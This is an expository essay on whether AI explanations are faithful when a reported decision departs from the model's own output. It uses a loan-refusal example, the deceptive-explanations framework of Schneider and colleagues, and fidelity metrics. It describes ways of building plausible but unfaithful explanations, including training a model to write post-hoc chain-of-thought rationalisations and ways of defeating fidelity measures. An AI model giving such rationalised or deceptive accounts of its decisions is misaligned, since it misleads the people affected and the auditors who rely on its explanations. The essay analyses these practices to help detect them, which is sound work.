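# Faithfulness of explanations when a reported decision departs from the model's own output

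## Model outputs, reported decisions and explanations

An AI system that helps to decide about a person usually gives that person a decision, such as the refusal of a loan, and an explanation of it. Researchers in explainable AI have developed many ways to produce the explanation, and most of them start from the decision that the model computed. But that decision can change at any of the steps between the computation and the letter or screen that the person reads. Even if the decision does not change, the explanation can leave out the real grounds or give grounds that had no influence.

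### One loan application

Suppose a bank uses a statistical model to score loan applications based on each applicant's payment history, income, existing debts and length of residence at the current address. The bank then compares the score with a cut-off. *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), guidance for examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, defines the cut-off as the point below which a bank will not extend credit. The cut-off here is 700 and the applicant scores 720, so the model's output is to approve the loan. An employee who dislikes the applicant refuses it anyway and writes to her that the bank's AI system turned her down because her existing debts are too high.

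Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, sketch the same case. In their medical version, a doctor overrules a model's choice of treatment, giving well-paying patients the best treatment and other patients whichever takes the doctor the least effort. The motives they list include personal dislike and laziness. A company may also fear that true explanations would let a rival reconstruct its model, and an insurer may want to keep using health data that the law forbids it to use.

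The approval is the *model's own output*, the decision the model computed for this input before any change. The refusal is the *reported decision*, which the bank gives the applicant as the model's. Since the two differ, the refusal is an *altered decision*. The applicant knows her own record, the refusal and the reason in the letter. She does not see the score, and the letter could have been worded exactly the same if the model really had scored her at 680 and refused her.

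### Where the decision can change

The most obvious source of change is a rule applied after the model runs. FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities*, in a chapter dated March 2007, notes that automated systems may combine the score with "rules or overlays", such as a check for bankruptcy on the credit file. An applicant can score 720 and still be refused under such a rule. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the US rules on credit refusals, gives other grounds for automatic denial, including a bad history with the same lender and being a minor. Whether such a rule changes the model's decision depends on what the bank calls the model. If the bank presents the score and rules as one system, the refusal is that system's output, but it would still be false to tell the applicant who scored 720 that her score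 was too low.

A person can also overrule a model's output. Banks call a decision that goes against the scoring system an override. The loan example is what the FDIC manual calls a high-side override, because the applicant clears the cut-off and the bank still declines her. Most high-side overrides have an ordinary cause, such as damaging information from outside the scoring process. The manual calls these informational overrides. It separates them from policy overrides, where management has set special rules for certain applications, and from intuitional overrides, where management relies on judgment instead of the scoring model. A refusal based on the employee's dislike would be classed as intuitional, if anyone recorded the reason. The high-side override rate is the number of applicants above the cut-off whom the bank refused, divided by all applicants above the cut-off. The FDIC guidance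 tells examiners to expect caution with overrides, because a high volume of them amounts to having no cut-off.

None of this is deceptive in itself, but the bank falsely credited the refusal to the model. If it had written that a member of staff reviewed the application and declined it, the applicant would have had a true account of who decided.

A different model may also produce the decision. A bank may rent a large model from an outside provider, which has a financial reason to run something cheaper. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) defines model substitution as the covert use of a model other than the one the provider advertises and bills for, such as Llama-3.1-70B in place of Llama-3.1-405B, or a version of the same model at lower numerical precision. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers partial substitution, in which the provider sends each request to the substitute with some probability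 ρ and to the advertised model otherwise. A small ρ still saves the provider money but is hard for an auditor to detect, because most answers come from the advertised model. An applicant whose file went to the substitute could be refused when the advertised model would have approved them, even though nobody at the bank had changed the decision.

Model substitution can also be disclosed to the user. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs automated safety checks on every request to its Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 models, and in its own apps an Opus model by default answers many of the requests that the checks block. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the user sees a notice, and the answer is labelled with the name of the model that wrote it. However, *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reported that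 the programming tool Claude Code logged the switch as a separate event and not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model they had tested. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that the switch occurred on roughly 8 percent of the tasks in its index. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic apologised for its handling of safeguards on Fable 5 and began to make those that apply to work on frontier language models visible to users.

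A language model's written decision can differ from its most probable one even before any outsider intervenes. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. If the bank's model puts 60 percent on "approve" and 40 percent on "refuse", and the software picks in proportion to these probabilities, four runs in ten will end in a written refusal of the same application. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) had their software always pick the most likely token, which reduces this variation, and recorded the probabilities of the possible answers alongside the text.

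When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, its own output is harder to identify than a credit score. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, can recover the final answer before the model has written any reasoning. If the reasoning then goes wrong, the model may state either the answer its text implies or the one it held beforehand. A bank can look up the 720 in its records, but a probe's reading is an inference, and an answer that changes during reasoning may have changed for a good reason.

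### Kinds of explanation

A *feature attribution* gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the decision. In the convention of Schneider and colleagues, a positive score means that the feature supports the decision, zero means that the decision does not depend on it, and a negative score means that it points to another decision. For the approval, the applicant's scores might be +0.6 for payment history, +0.3 for income, −0.2 for existing debts and 0 for length of residence. Three methods of computing such scores recur in the literature:

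- LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour in the neighbourhood of one input and reads the scores off the simple model.
- SHAP, which builds on Lloyd Shapley's work in game theory, averages what a feature adds to the result across many combinations of the other features.
- GradCAM, for neural networks, uses gradients (how strongly a decision's score responds to small changes in an internal layer) to mark the parts of the input that count most.

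An attribution always explains some stated decision. Schneider and colleagues write the explanation method as a function of the input, the model and a decision, which need not be the one the model reached. The employee can therefore ask the software why the model would refuse this applicant. With only two possible decisions, the attributions change sign, and existing debts have the highest value, +0.2. The reason in the letter is a real finding about the model, but it is given for a decision the model did not make. This is a *supporting explanation*, which gives the grounds on which a model would reach the reported decision, even if it did not reach it.

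A *surrogate model* is a simple model, such as a short decision tree, fitted to imitate a complex one and presented as its explanation. The bank might publish a tree that refuses anyone whose debts exceed 40 percent of income or who has missed payments, and approves everyone else. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that a surrogate produces decisions that can be compared with the model's, while attribution scores don't predict anything by themselves. LIME combines the two approaches by fitting a local surrogate to obtain its scores.

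*Free-text reasons* are explanations in ordinary language, like the sentence in the bank's letter. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes different orders in which a language model can produce them. In predict-then-explain, the model chooses an answer, then writes an explanation from the input and that answer. In explain-then-predict, it writes the explanation first and uses it to help derive the answer. Free text can draw on background knowledge that isn't in the input, which makes it more expressive than a set of scores but also harder to test. A researcher can check a score by deleting a high-scoring word from the input and running the model again, but this test can't be applied to a sentence that was never in the input.

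*Chain of thought* is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. Researchers introduced it mainly to raise accuracy on problems with several steps, and its use as an explanation is a by-product. Because the text comes first, the answer can depend on it. Siegel and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects how the model decided, and causal faithfulness if the answer also depends on the written reasoning. A letter written after a refusal can have explanatory faithfulness at best.

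### Faithfulness and plausibility

The standard distinction between plausibility and faithfulness comes from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's decision. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, a text generator that learned from explanations written by humans will produce plausible reasons, with no guarantee that they reflect the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst outcome, since an implausible one would at least make the judge suspicious.

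They also deny that people can judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They argue that improved user performance does not establish faithfulness either. In their counterexample, an invented system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although every highlight gives a false account of the model.

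Usefulness still matters to the applicant. Sun treats utility as a separate dimension of quality from the other two, but for a person who wants to act on an explanation, utility depends heavily on faithfulness. Subhash and colleagues illustrate this with a loan applicant who should get a different decision if she changes the features on the list. In the running example, she might spend a year paying off her debts and come back with a score of 750, and the same employee could refuse her again because her debts were never the reason for the refusal.

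Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and loses information, so the two will disagree on some inputs. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may vary across tasks and regions of the input space. In a follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical problem, because the recipient wants to understand the decision and has not asked to be persuaded of it. Language models make this problem worse because they are built to produce fluent text. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) cites evidence that users over-rely on chain-of-thought explanations even when these are wrong.

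Subhash and colleagues surveyed the mathematical definitions in this literature and found papers using the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. They treat "fidelity" and "faithfulness" as synonyms, while Jacovi and Goldberg reserve "fidelity" for how well an explanation that is itself a model reproduces the original model's decisions.

### Post-hoc rationalisation

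*Post-hoc rationalisation* means making a decision look justified, after it is fixed, by giving reasons that did not produce it. Not every explanation generated after a decision is a rationalisation. LIME and SHAP, which the literature calls post-hoc methods, also run after the decision, but they are designed to recover what influenced the model and may succeed. The employee's letter is a rationalisation because the debts played no part in the refusal.

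*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* applies a similar idea to language models, where reasoning is post-hoc if the model's answer was settled before the chain of thought began. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how to train a model to do this. The researchers appended the correct answer to each question, asked for "plausible reasoning for this answer", and trained the model to respond with a chain of thought and then the answer. They had trained the ordinary baseline model on the same chains of thought, so the wording does not mark them as rationalisations. Their role differs because the answer was already in the prompt.

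### Correct, the model's, and for the real reasons

Someone who receives the bank's letter may ask whether the refusal was right, whether it came from the model, and whether the debts were the true reason. Each question requires different evidence, though people tend to treat an answer to one as an answer to the others.

Correctness depends on the facts or the law, such as whether the applicant would have repaid and whether the bank was entitled to consider the factors it did. A model's own output can be incorrect. If the credit file contains an error, the 720 is wrong too, and an employee who spots the error and refuses the loan makes the decision more accurate by departing from the model. Even if a bank accurately reported its model's refusal and the model's reliance on a feature that stands in for ethnicity, the refusal could still be unlawful.

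Determining whether a reported decision is the model's own requires a record of what the model computed for that input. An accurate decision or a sensible explanation is not evidence either way.

Checking whether an explanation is faithful requires comparing its reasons with the process that led to the decision. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) notes that an explanation can be plausible and objectively correct but still unfaithful, if the model reached the same conclusion in another way. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* gives the example of a model that held the right answer before writing faulty reasoning. The model can then state the right answer, which contradicts its reasoning, or follow the reasoning to a wrong answer. Most users would prefer the right answer, even though giving it makes the reasoning unfaithful.

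In the loan example, nobody will learn whether the applicant would have repaid, because the bank never lent her the money. The refusal did not come from the model. The reason in the letter is harder to classify as true or false, because high debts would have been the model's basis for a refusal, but the actual cause was dislike. An explanation can closely match the model and still misstate why this applicant was refused. Schneider and colleagues therefore treat the truth of the decision and the truth of the explanation as independent, which gives four combinations, and score them with two separate measures, decision fidelity and explanation fidelity.

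## The four combinations of true and false decision and explanation

Schneider and colleagues describe the loan case with two models. The *reference model*, written M∗, is the one the bank claims to use. Its developers trained it for accuracy and did not build it to deceive, though it may be unfair. The *deceiver's model*, written Mᴰ, produces the decision that reaches the applicant. It may be M∗ with a few decisions changed by simple rules, or a different model. For an applicant with record X, M∗(X) is the model's own output and Mᴰ(X) is the reported decision. In the running example, M∗(X) is an approval and Mᴰ(X) is a refusal.

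The explanations need their own notation. H∗ is a trusted method such as LIME or SHAP, and H∗(X, Y, M) is its account of why model M would reach decision Y for input X. The method need not be perfect, provided that the recipient trusts it and understands how it behaves. Hᴰ(X) is the explanation that the recipient actually gets, and the deceiver may build it from any information at all. The deceiver wants her to believe that

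- Mᴰ(X) = M∗(X), so the decision came from the reference model, and
- Hᴰ(X) = H∗(X, Mᴰ(X), Mᴰ), so the explanation is the one the trusted method would give for the reported decision.

Either equation can hold without the other. This produces a table with four cells, and the bank could have sent our applicant a letter from any of them:

| | Decision is the model's own (approval) | Decision is altered (refusal) |
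|---|---|---|
| **Explanation matches the reference explanation** | "Approved because of your payment history and income" | "Refused because your existing debts are too high" |
| **Explanation does not match it** | "Approved because you have lived at your address for so long" | "Refused because you have not lived at your address for long enough" |

Naming the cells in words is safest because Schneider and colleagues, who published the framework at a conference in 2022, use two-letter labels and switch the order of the letters partway through the paper. "FT" means an unaltered decision with an incorrect explanation in their table, but an altered decision with a supporting explanation in their experiments.

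### The loan letters

In the approval letter that cites payment history and income, both the decision and the explanation are true. The letter omits her debts, which counted slightly against her. Schneider and colleagues allow such omissions when they discuss detection, where they assume that, for readability, explanations list only the features that favour the decision.

A bank might also approve the loan but lie about why, perhaps to protect its model from competitors. Schneider and colleagues call this obfuscation and simulate it by multiplying each feature's score by 1 + r, where r is a random number between −k and k. If k is 0.5, the bank could report the applicant's payment history (really +0.6) as anything from 0.3 to 0.9, and her income (really +0.3) as anything from 0.15 to 0.45. Income might then appear to matter more than payment history. The bank might also want to hide that its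 model uses an attribute such as gender or race, which could bring legal trouble or damage its reputation. In that case, it sets the scores of the features it wants to hide to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Online shops also have a motive to lie, since they attach explanations to product recommendations in the hope of selling more.

Some explanations remain true even under a policy of hiding a feature. Length of residence has a score of 0 for our applicant, so a bank that always hid it would still send her a true explanation. Schneider and colleagues similarly point out that gender might influence a hiring model's decisions in general, while one candidate's qualifications are enough on their own to get them hired.

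The refusal that cites length of residence combines a false decision with a false explanation. The model gives that feature no weight for either decision, so anyone who could run the trusted method on the model would see that the stated reason was wrong. The letter about debts would pass the same check, because debts do count towards a refusal. Schneider and colleagues assume that recipients find the reference explanation the most convincing, arguing that any false explanation must contain some reason that a person can fault. They later tested people's reactions in a user study. If the assumption holds, an employee who wants to get away with an altered decision would do best to give the model's real reasons for refusing.

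### How a supporting explanation hides the cause

The letter about debts therefore sits in the "true to model" row, even though the employee refused the loan out of dislike. The reference explanation, H∗(X, Mᴰ(X), Mᴰ), is an account of why Mᴰ refused. Mᴰ is the bank's model plus the employee, so an ideal account would mention the dislike. But a feature attribution can only score features in the applicant's record, which doesn't include the employee's feelings. At best, it can find whatever in the record points towards refusal, which is the debts.

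Suppose that, instead of relying on the employee, the bank had secretly added a rule refusing anyone who has lived at their address for less than two years. Length of residence is in the record, so a good method applied to Mᴰ would identify it, and the same letter about debts would count as false. So whether a cover story counts as a true explanation depends on whether the hidden cause is recorded in the bank's data.

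Schneider and colleagues aren't entirely consistent about which model the reference explanation comes from. In one sentence they compute it on M∗ instead of Mᴰ, and in their experiments they take it from the reference network, at the output for the reported decision. By that standard, the letter about debts would also count as true under the secret rule, because the rule isn't part of M∗.

Model substitution can also belong in the cell "altered decision with supporting explanation". If a cheaper model refused the applicant because of her debts, and the bank reported that reason while claiming to have used the expensive model, the decision would be altered but the reason would be real. Paying off her debts could then change the answer, which it would not do in the employee's case. I don't think a recipient would regard the employee's cover story and an honest account of the wrong model as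 equally truthful, although both belong in this cell.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, describe a manager in a similar position to the employee. The manager cites lack of budget when rejecting a proposed upgrade, but is really worried about how the upgrade would affect the manager's own role. Lack of budget may still be a good justification for the rejection. But finding the money wouldn't change the manager's mind, so nobody can rely on the stated reason when deciding what to do next.

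### When a system openly overrules its model

Some systems override a model's output without deceiving anybody. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes one called REFLEX, which adds a reasoning layer to a language model. Given a multiple-choice question, REFLEX turns each option into a statement and asks the model whether that statement is true. It then asks the model for reasons that would imply the statement, checks whether the model accepts those reasons and the inference from them, and repeats the process on the reasons. The result is a *belief graph*, a network of statements and rules, each with a confidence attached. The graphs average more than 350 nodes per question.

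The model's answers often contradict each other. For example, it rated as false the statement that heating ice will leave a puddle. Yet it rated as true that heating ice makes it melt, that melting results in a puddle, and that these two facts imply the statement it had rated as false. REFLEX resolves such conflicts with a solver, a program that searches for the consistent set of beliefs with the lowest total penalty. The penalty for reversing a belief is the model's confidence in that belief, and the penalty for breaking a rule is the confidence in that rule. If the model were 0.3 confident that there will be no puddle and at least 0.8 confident in each of the two facts and the implication (my numbers), the lowest penalty would come from accepting the puddle. REFLEX did so and got the question right. In another example, the model rated as true that giraffes and spiders both give live birth,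 with more confidence about spiders. Its own answer would have been "spider", but REFLEX changed it to "giraffe".

Kassner and colleagues measured consistency as how often the system believes a rule's conclusion when it believes the rule's premises. On three sets of questions, the reasoning layer raised consistency from 85.7–88.2 percent to 95.9–96.6 percent. The revised answers fit better with the model's other beliefs, but accuracy hardly changed, going from 79.4 to 79.9 percent on one set, from 74.0 to 75.0 on another, and from 80.2 to 80.0 on the third. Sometimes the layer made a correct answer wrong. In one case, the model correctly denied that river deltas can always provide fresh water, but it also strongly believed that a delta is a kind of reservoir and that reservoirs can always provide fresh water, so REFLEX reversed the correct belief and gave the wrong answer.

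After the solver has run, REFLEX discards the rules that still conflict with the revised beliefs and chooses its answer from the graph that remains. Kassner and colleagues call this graph a faithful explanation of how the overall system reached its answer, but they make no claim about how the language model inside that system reasons.

In the notation of Schneider and colleagues, if M∗ is the language model and Mᴰ the whole REFLEX system, then "giraffe" is an altered decision and the belief graph is a true explanation of Mᴰ. This puts REFLEX in the same cell as the employee's letter. Kassner and colleagues don't mislead readers, because they present the answer as the system's. A company that displayed the same answer and graph under the heading "What the language model believes" would mislead its users, who couldn't tell from the final graph that the model's own answer was "spider". They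 would need to see the graph from before the repairs.

An explanation's truthfulness depends on which system the provider claims to describe. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which also includes the business rules and automatic lists around the model. If a bank applies a bankruptcy check after the model's score, for example, it may choose to describe either the model or the system. The employee's letter reports the lending process's decision but gives the scoring model's reason, so it is false as a description of either.

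### Simplified or deceptive

Even when it is clear which system an explanation describes, it can be hard to tell which of the table's two rows the explanation belongs in. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge a "grey area" in which one person may call an explanation deceptive and another inaccurate or simplified. Their measure of explanation fidelity falls with any mismatch between the scores, whether or not the mismatch matters to anyone.

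Scientists often use false assumptions, so Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, looks to science for a better way to tell legitimate simplifications from illegitimate ones. On the theory Sullivan borrows, a simplification is legitimate if it distorts only things that make no difference to the result. The ideal gas law, for example, treats gas particles as if they never interacted. They do interact, but at low pressure and high temperature this makes almost no difference to how pressure, volume and temperature are related. Sullivan contrasts this with a 2021 model of nitrogen pollution from RIVM, the Dutch public health institute. To save computation, its modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. As a result, the model attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the institute later dropped the assumption.

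Sullivan considers several ways to turn this into a test for explanations. The most useful one here is *elimination*, which removes the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant and reruns the original model to see whether the decision stays the same. In the loan example, if the applicant's scores add up and the model approves any total above zero, her full record comes to 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.7 and is approved. For the approval letter that cites payment history and income, we remove debts and length of residence. The total becomes 0.9 and the model still approves, so the letter is a fair simplification. For the refusal letter, we remove everything except debts. The total becomes −0.2 and the model refuses, although it approved the full record, so the letter fails the test. An auditor with access to M∗ could therefore use elimination to reject a supporting explanation that Schneider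 and colleagues would place in the "true to model" row.

A stricter-sounding rule, *map*, requires an explanatory model to give the same decision as the original for every possible input. Sullivan cites a comparison in which the best method only approached 85 percent agreement, with LIME often lower. Even perfect agreement wouldn't be enough, since two models can reach the same decisions on different grounds. Either rule can be relaxed to hold only with some minimum probability. That may be fine for a developer looking for bugs, but the most probable reason is a poor substitute for an applicant who wants to know the actual reason she was refused.

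Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP often fail as idealisations. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had tested elimination, so the argument relies partly on less direct evidence, from studies in which researchers built models that caused both methods to miss the most important feature.

An explanation can also deceive when everything in it is true. Martens and colleagues give an example that uses a *counterfactual explanation*, which states a change to the input that would have reversed the decision. A bank tells a woman that it would have approved her loan if she had an income above $3,000, had spent ten more years in her job and had asked for $100,000 less. This is true, but the bank deliberately leaves out that it would also have approved the loan if she had been a man. The bank can't defend this omission as a harmless simplification, because gender alone would have changed the decision.

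The definitions given by Schneider and colleagues assume a deceiver, but a misleading explanation misinforms its recipient whether or not anyone intended it to. *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) therefore separates intentional from unintentional deception, and traces the problem to technical limitations, cognitive biases, organisational priorities and malice. I find this more useful for describing harm than for assigning blame, because the employee lied to the applicant but a bank that unknowingly relied on a bad run of LIME did not.

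### Are post-hoc explanations mere rationalisations?

So far I have assumed that a trusted method can supply the reference explanation. Some critics doubt that the usual post-hoc methods can. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations of complex models "must be wrong". If an explanation captured everything the model computes, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. Jacovi and Goldberg also accept that no explanation is perfectly faithful, but Rudin draws the harsher conclusion that someone who reads a surrogate that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time can't know whether their own case is in the other 10 percent.

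Rudin thinks it is an even bigger problem that a surrogate can agree with the model for the wrong reasons. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well not depend on race except through age and criminal history, which are correlated with it. If so, a surrogate that gives race as the reason would reproduce the decisions accurately but explain them falsely. This is an unaltered decision with an incorrect explanation, though nobody was trying to deceive. Rudin suggests calling such explanations "summaries of predictions" instead.

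A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that a network relied on. Rudin shows a photo of a dog for which the map supporting "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map supporting "transverse flute". If a method produces nearly the same evidence for every answer, then someone who wants to report a false answer can always support it with an explanation that looks as good as the real one.

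Hatherley and colleagues, who defend post-hoc explanations, collect similar complaints from medicine. Babic and colleagues call these explanations "fool's gold" and say they merely rationalise a black box's outputs. Another team found that some methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models.

Hatherley and colleagues defend unfaithful explanations by pointing out that human experts also give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgment, and that we rely on experts anyway. They cite a study in which radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately with saliency maps than with the black-box system alone. Radiologists with the maps were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. In another study, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change if its input changed. Hatherley and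 colleagues accept that other experiments had poor results, including some in which explanations made people defer to the machine more. They think designers can reduce this risk, for example by making doctors record their own judgment before they see the AI's.

I think both sides are right about different things. Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong is strongest against a surrogate for an entire model, because an explanation of one decision can be correct about that decision without reproducing the model elsewhere. Her COMPAS argument is harder to answer because it applies even when the surrogate gets the decision right. The lung-lesion result is good evidence that saliency maps are useful, but weak evidence about whether they are faithful. As Jacovi and Goldberg's invented highlighter showed, entirely false explanations can help people make better decisions. The study on predicting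 a model's behaviour is more relevant to faithfulness, since people who can make those predictions have learned something true about the model.

The interests of whoever gives the explanation and whoever receives it also matter a lot. A radiologist and the developer of a diagnostic tool both want the right diagnosis, but a bank and the applicant it refused may want opposite things. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that in such a conflict there is no single correct explanation to hold the provider to, and that this ambiguity lets the provider devise explanations that nobody can contest. Martens and colleagues note that approximate SHAP can return two different sets of important features for the same decision when run twice with different random seeds. A bank could therefore, without tampering with the method, run it several times and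 send the applicant whichever result it liked best.

Rudin proposes instead using models simple enough to need no separate explanation. She reports that three rules based on age and the number of past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. A bank employee could still lie about such a model's output. But if the bank had published its rules, our applicant could apply them to her own record, find that she qualifies, and ask why she was refused.

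## Measuring decision fidelity and explanation fidelity

Sorting letters into true and false doesn't show how false each one is. An auditor with thousands of letters would want a score for each, and Schneider and colleagues propose two scores, one for the decision and one for the explanation.

### The two formulas

*Decision fidelity* is how well the model's own output can be recovered from the input and the explanation:

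Decision fidelity = −L(g(X, Hᴰ(X)), M∗(X))

As before, X is the applicant's record, Hᴰ(X) is the explanation she received, and M∗(X) is the model's own output. The classifier g is a second model that guesses the decision from the record and the explanation. The loss L penalizes wrong guesses. In the simplest version, it is 0 for a right guess and 1 for a wrong one, so decision fidelity is 0 at best and −1 at worst. If g guesses correctly for 92 applicants out of 100, the average is −0.08.

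This formula does not include the reported decision, Mᴰ(X). Despite its name, decision fidelity therefore doesn't test whether the bank reported the decision truthfully.

*Explanation fidelity* is how closely the explanation given matches the reference explanation for the reported decision:

Explanation fidelity = 1 − ‖H∗(X, Mᴰ(X), Mᴰ) − Hᴰ(X)‖ / ‖H∗(X, Mᴰ(X), Mᴰ)‖

The reference explanation, H∗(X, Mᴰ(X), Mᴰ), and the explanation given, Hᴰ(X), are both lists of scores, one per feature. The double bars denote a list's length as a vector. The numerator is the distance between the two explanations, and the denominator is the length of the reference. A perfect match scores 1. Schneider and colleagues don't specify which distance to use, but the usual choice is Euclidean distance, which squares each difference, adds the squares and takes the square root.

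### A worked example

For example, a bank's model might use only income, existing debts and postcode. For one applicant, income contributes 9 points towards approval, while debts contribute 3 points and postcode 4 points towards refusal. The total is 9 − 3 − 4 = 2. The model approves any total above zero, so it approves this applicant, but an employee reports a refusal.

If explanations list only the features that favour the stated decision, the reference explanation for the refusal is debts 3, postcode 4. (It comes from the bank's own model, as it does in the experiments of Schneider and colleagues.) Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The bank could send the applicant any of these:

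| Explanation given | Distance from the reference | Explanation fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Debts 3, postcode 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Debts 3, postcode omitted | 4 | 0.2 |
| Nothing | 5 | 0 |
| Debts 6, postcode 8 (both doubled) | 5 | 0 |
| Debts 9, postcode 12 (both tripled) | 10 | −1 |
| Debts −3, postcode −4 (signs reversed) | 10 | −1 |

An explanation that triples the scores exaggerates the real reasons for a refusal, while one that reverses their signs presents those reasons as reasons for approval. Both get the same fidelity score, even though they mean opposite things to the applicant. Doubling the scores keeps their order and proportions, but it is rated no better than giving no explanation.

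Explanation fidelity also has no lower bound. If the bank multiplies every score by c, it is 1 − |c − 1|, so multiplying by ten gives −8. Measuring distance another way wouldn't help, because rescaling and reversal give the same results under any standard measure of length. Only the result for omission changes. With the sum of absolute differences, for instance, leaving out postcode gives 1 − 4/7, or about 0.43.

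An average over many letters can therefore mislead, since one wildly exaggerated explanation can cancel out several perfect ones. A seriously distorted explanation can also get a middling score. In the earlier obfuscation example, a bank that reported payment history as 0.3 instead of 0.6, and income as 0.45 instead of 0.3, would reverse their order and still score 0.5. A bank that doubled every value, which keeps the proportions correct, would score 0.

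One remedy is to compare only the directions of the two lists, using the cosine of the angle between them. Doubled and tripled scores then get 1, reversed scores get −1, and the explanation without postcode gets 0.6. Subhash and colleagues list cosine distance among the ways researchers compare explanations, along with rank correlation and the overlap between the top few features. But exaggerating every score by the same factor doesn't change the cosine, which is a problem if the applicant takes the scores literally. If the letter says she lost 9 points for her debts when she lost 3, she will expect too much from paying them off.

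### Both measures across the four combinations

Decision fidelity depends on what g does with an explanation. Suppose that g simply chooses whichever decision the listed features favour:

| Reported decision | Explanation given | Decision fidelity | Explanation fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval (the model's own) | Income 9, matching the reference | 0 | 1 |
| Approval (the model's own) | Income 18, exaggerated | 0 | 0 |
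| Refusal (altered) | Debts 3, postcode 4, matching the reference | −1 | 1 |
| Refusal (altered) | Debts 3, postcode omitted | −1 | 0.2 |
| Refusal (altered) | Income 9, the real reason for the approval | 0 | −1.06 |

In the last row, the employee changes the decision but forgets to change the explanation, so the letter refuses the loan but cites the applicant's high income. From that explanation, g correctly predicts that the model approved her, so decision fidelity is at its maximum although the reported decision is false. Explanation fidelity is very low because high income is no reason to refuse a loan. An attentive applicant would notice the contradiction. The supporting explanation in the third row contains no such contradiction, and its explanation fidelity is perfect.

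With this simple g, only the honest letter gets the top score on both measures. This no longer holds once g learns from data. Suppose the bank reverses every decision and always attaches an explanation that supports the reversed decision. If g trains on the model's real outputs, it will learn that reasons for refusal accompany the model's approvals, and it will recover every output. Both measures then reach their maximum, although every reported decision is false.

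Schneider and colleagues give a milder case, in which a bank reports true decisions but multiplies each feature's score by its own fixed positive number. Decision fidelity can stay at its maximum even when explanation fidelity is very low, because g can learn the multipliers and undo them.

The applicant can't calculate either measure, because decision fidelity requires the model's real output and explanation fidelity requires running the trusted method on the model. An auditor who has the real outputs can find altered decisions by comparing M∗(X) with the letter, and doesn't need decision fidelity for that. The auditor can use decision fidelity to check whether the explanations carry any information about the model's decisions, but only if g uses the explanations.

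### When the classifier ignores the explanation

Schneider and colleagues describe decision fidelity as a prediction from "the explanation only", but their formula also gives the classifier g the record. A good enough classifier can then reproduce the bank's model from the records without using the explanations. Similarly, in their own experiments with text, classifiers that should have learned from explanations sometimes relied on the raw text, and their accuracy hardly varied even when the explanations varied a lot. To prevent this, they multiplied a numerical representation of each word by that word's explanation score, so that the classifier could not easily separate the two.

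*Simulatability* deals with the problem by subtraction. It is the extent to which an explanation helps a person or a program (the simulator) to predict what a model will do. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, use this version:

Simulatability = accuracy with the input and the explanation − accuracy with the input alone

Suppose g predicts 95 percent of the bank's decisions from the records alone and 96 percent when it also has the explanations. Average decision fidelity looks high at −0.04, even though the explanations added only one percentage point. The subtraction also shows when an explanation makes a prediction worse. If a simulator would have correctly predicted an approval from the applicant's record but predicts a refusal after reading an explanation that mentions her debts, the score for that case is −1.

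Simulatability is also an imperfect measure of faithfulness. An explanation consisting only of "the model approved this application" would make every prediction correct without giving any reason for the decision. And if the simulator can already predict nearly every decision without an explanation, even a perfectly faithful one can barely improve its accuracy.

A surrogate model can't be ignored in this way, because the explanation itself makes the predictions. The standard measure is *surrogate agreement*, the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the model reach the same decision. If the bank publishes a decision tree and the applicant follows it, the tree takes the place of g. A tree that agrees with the model for 90 percent of applicants has an average decision fidelity of −0.10.

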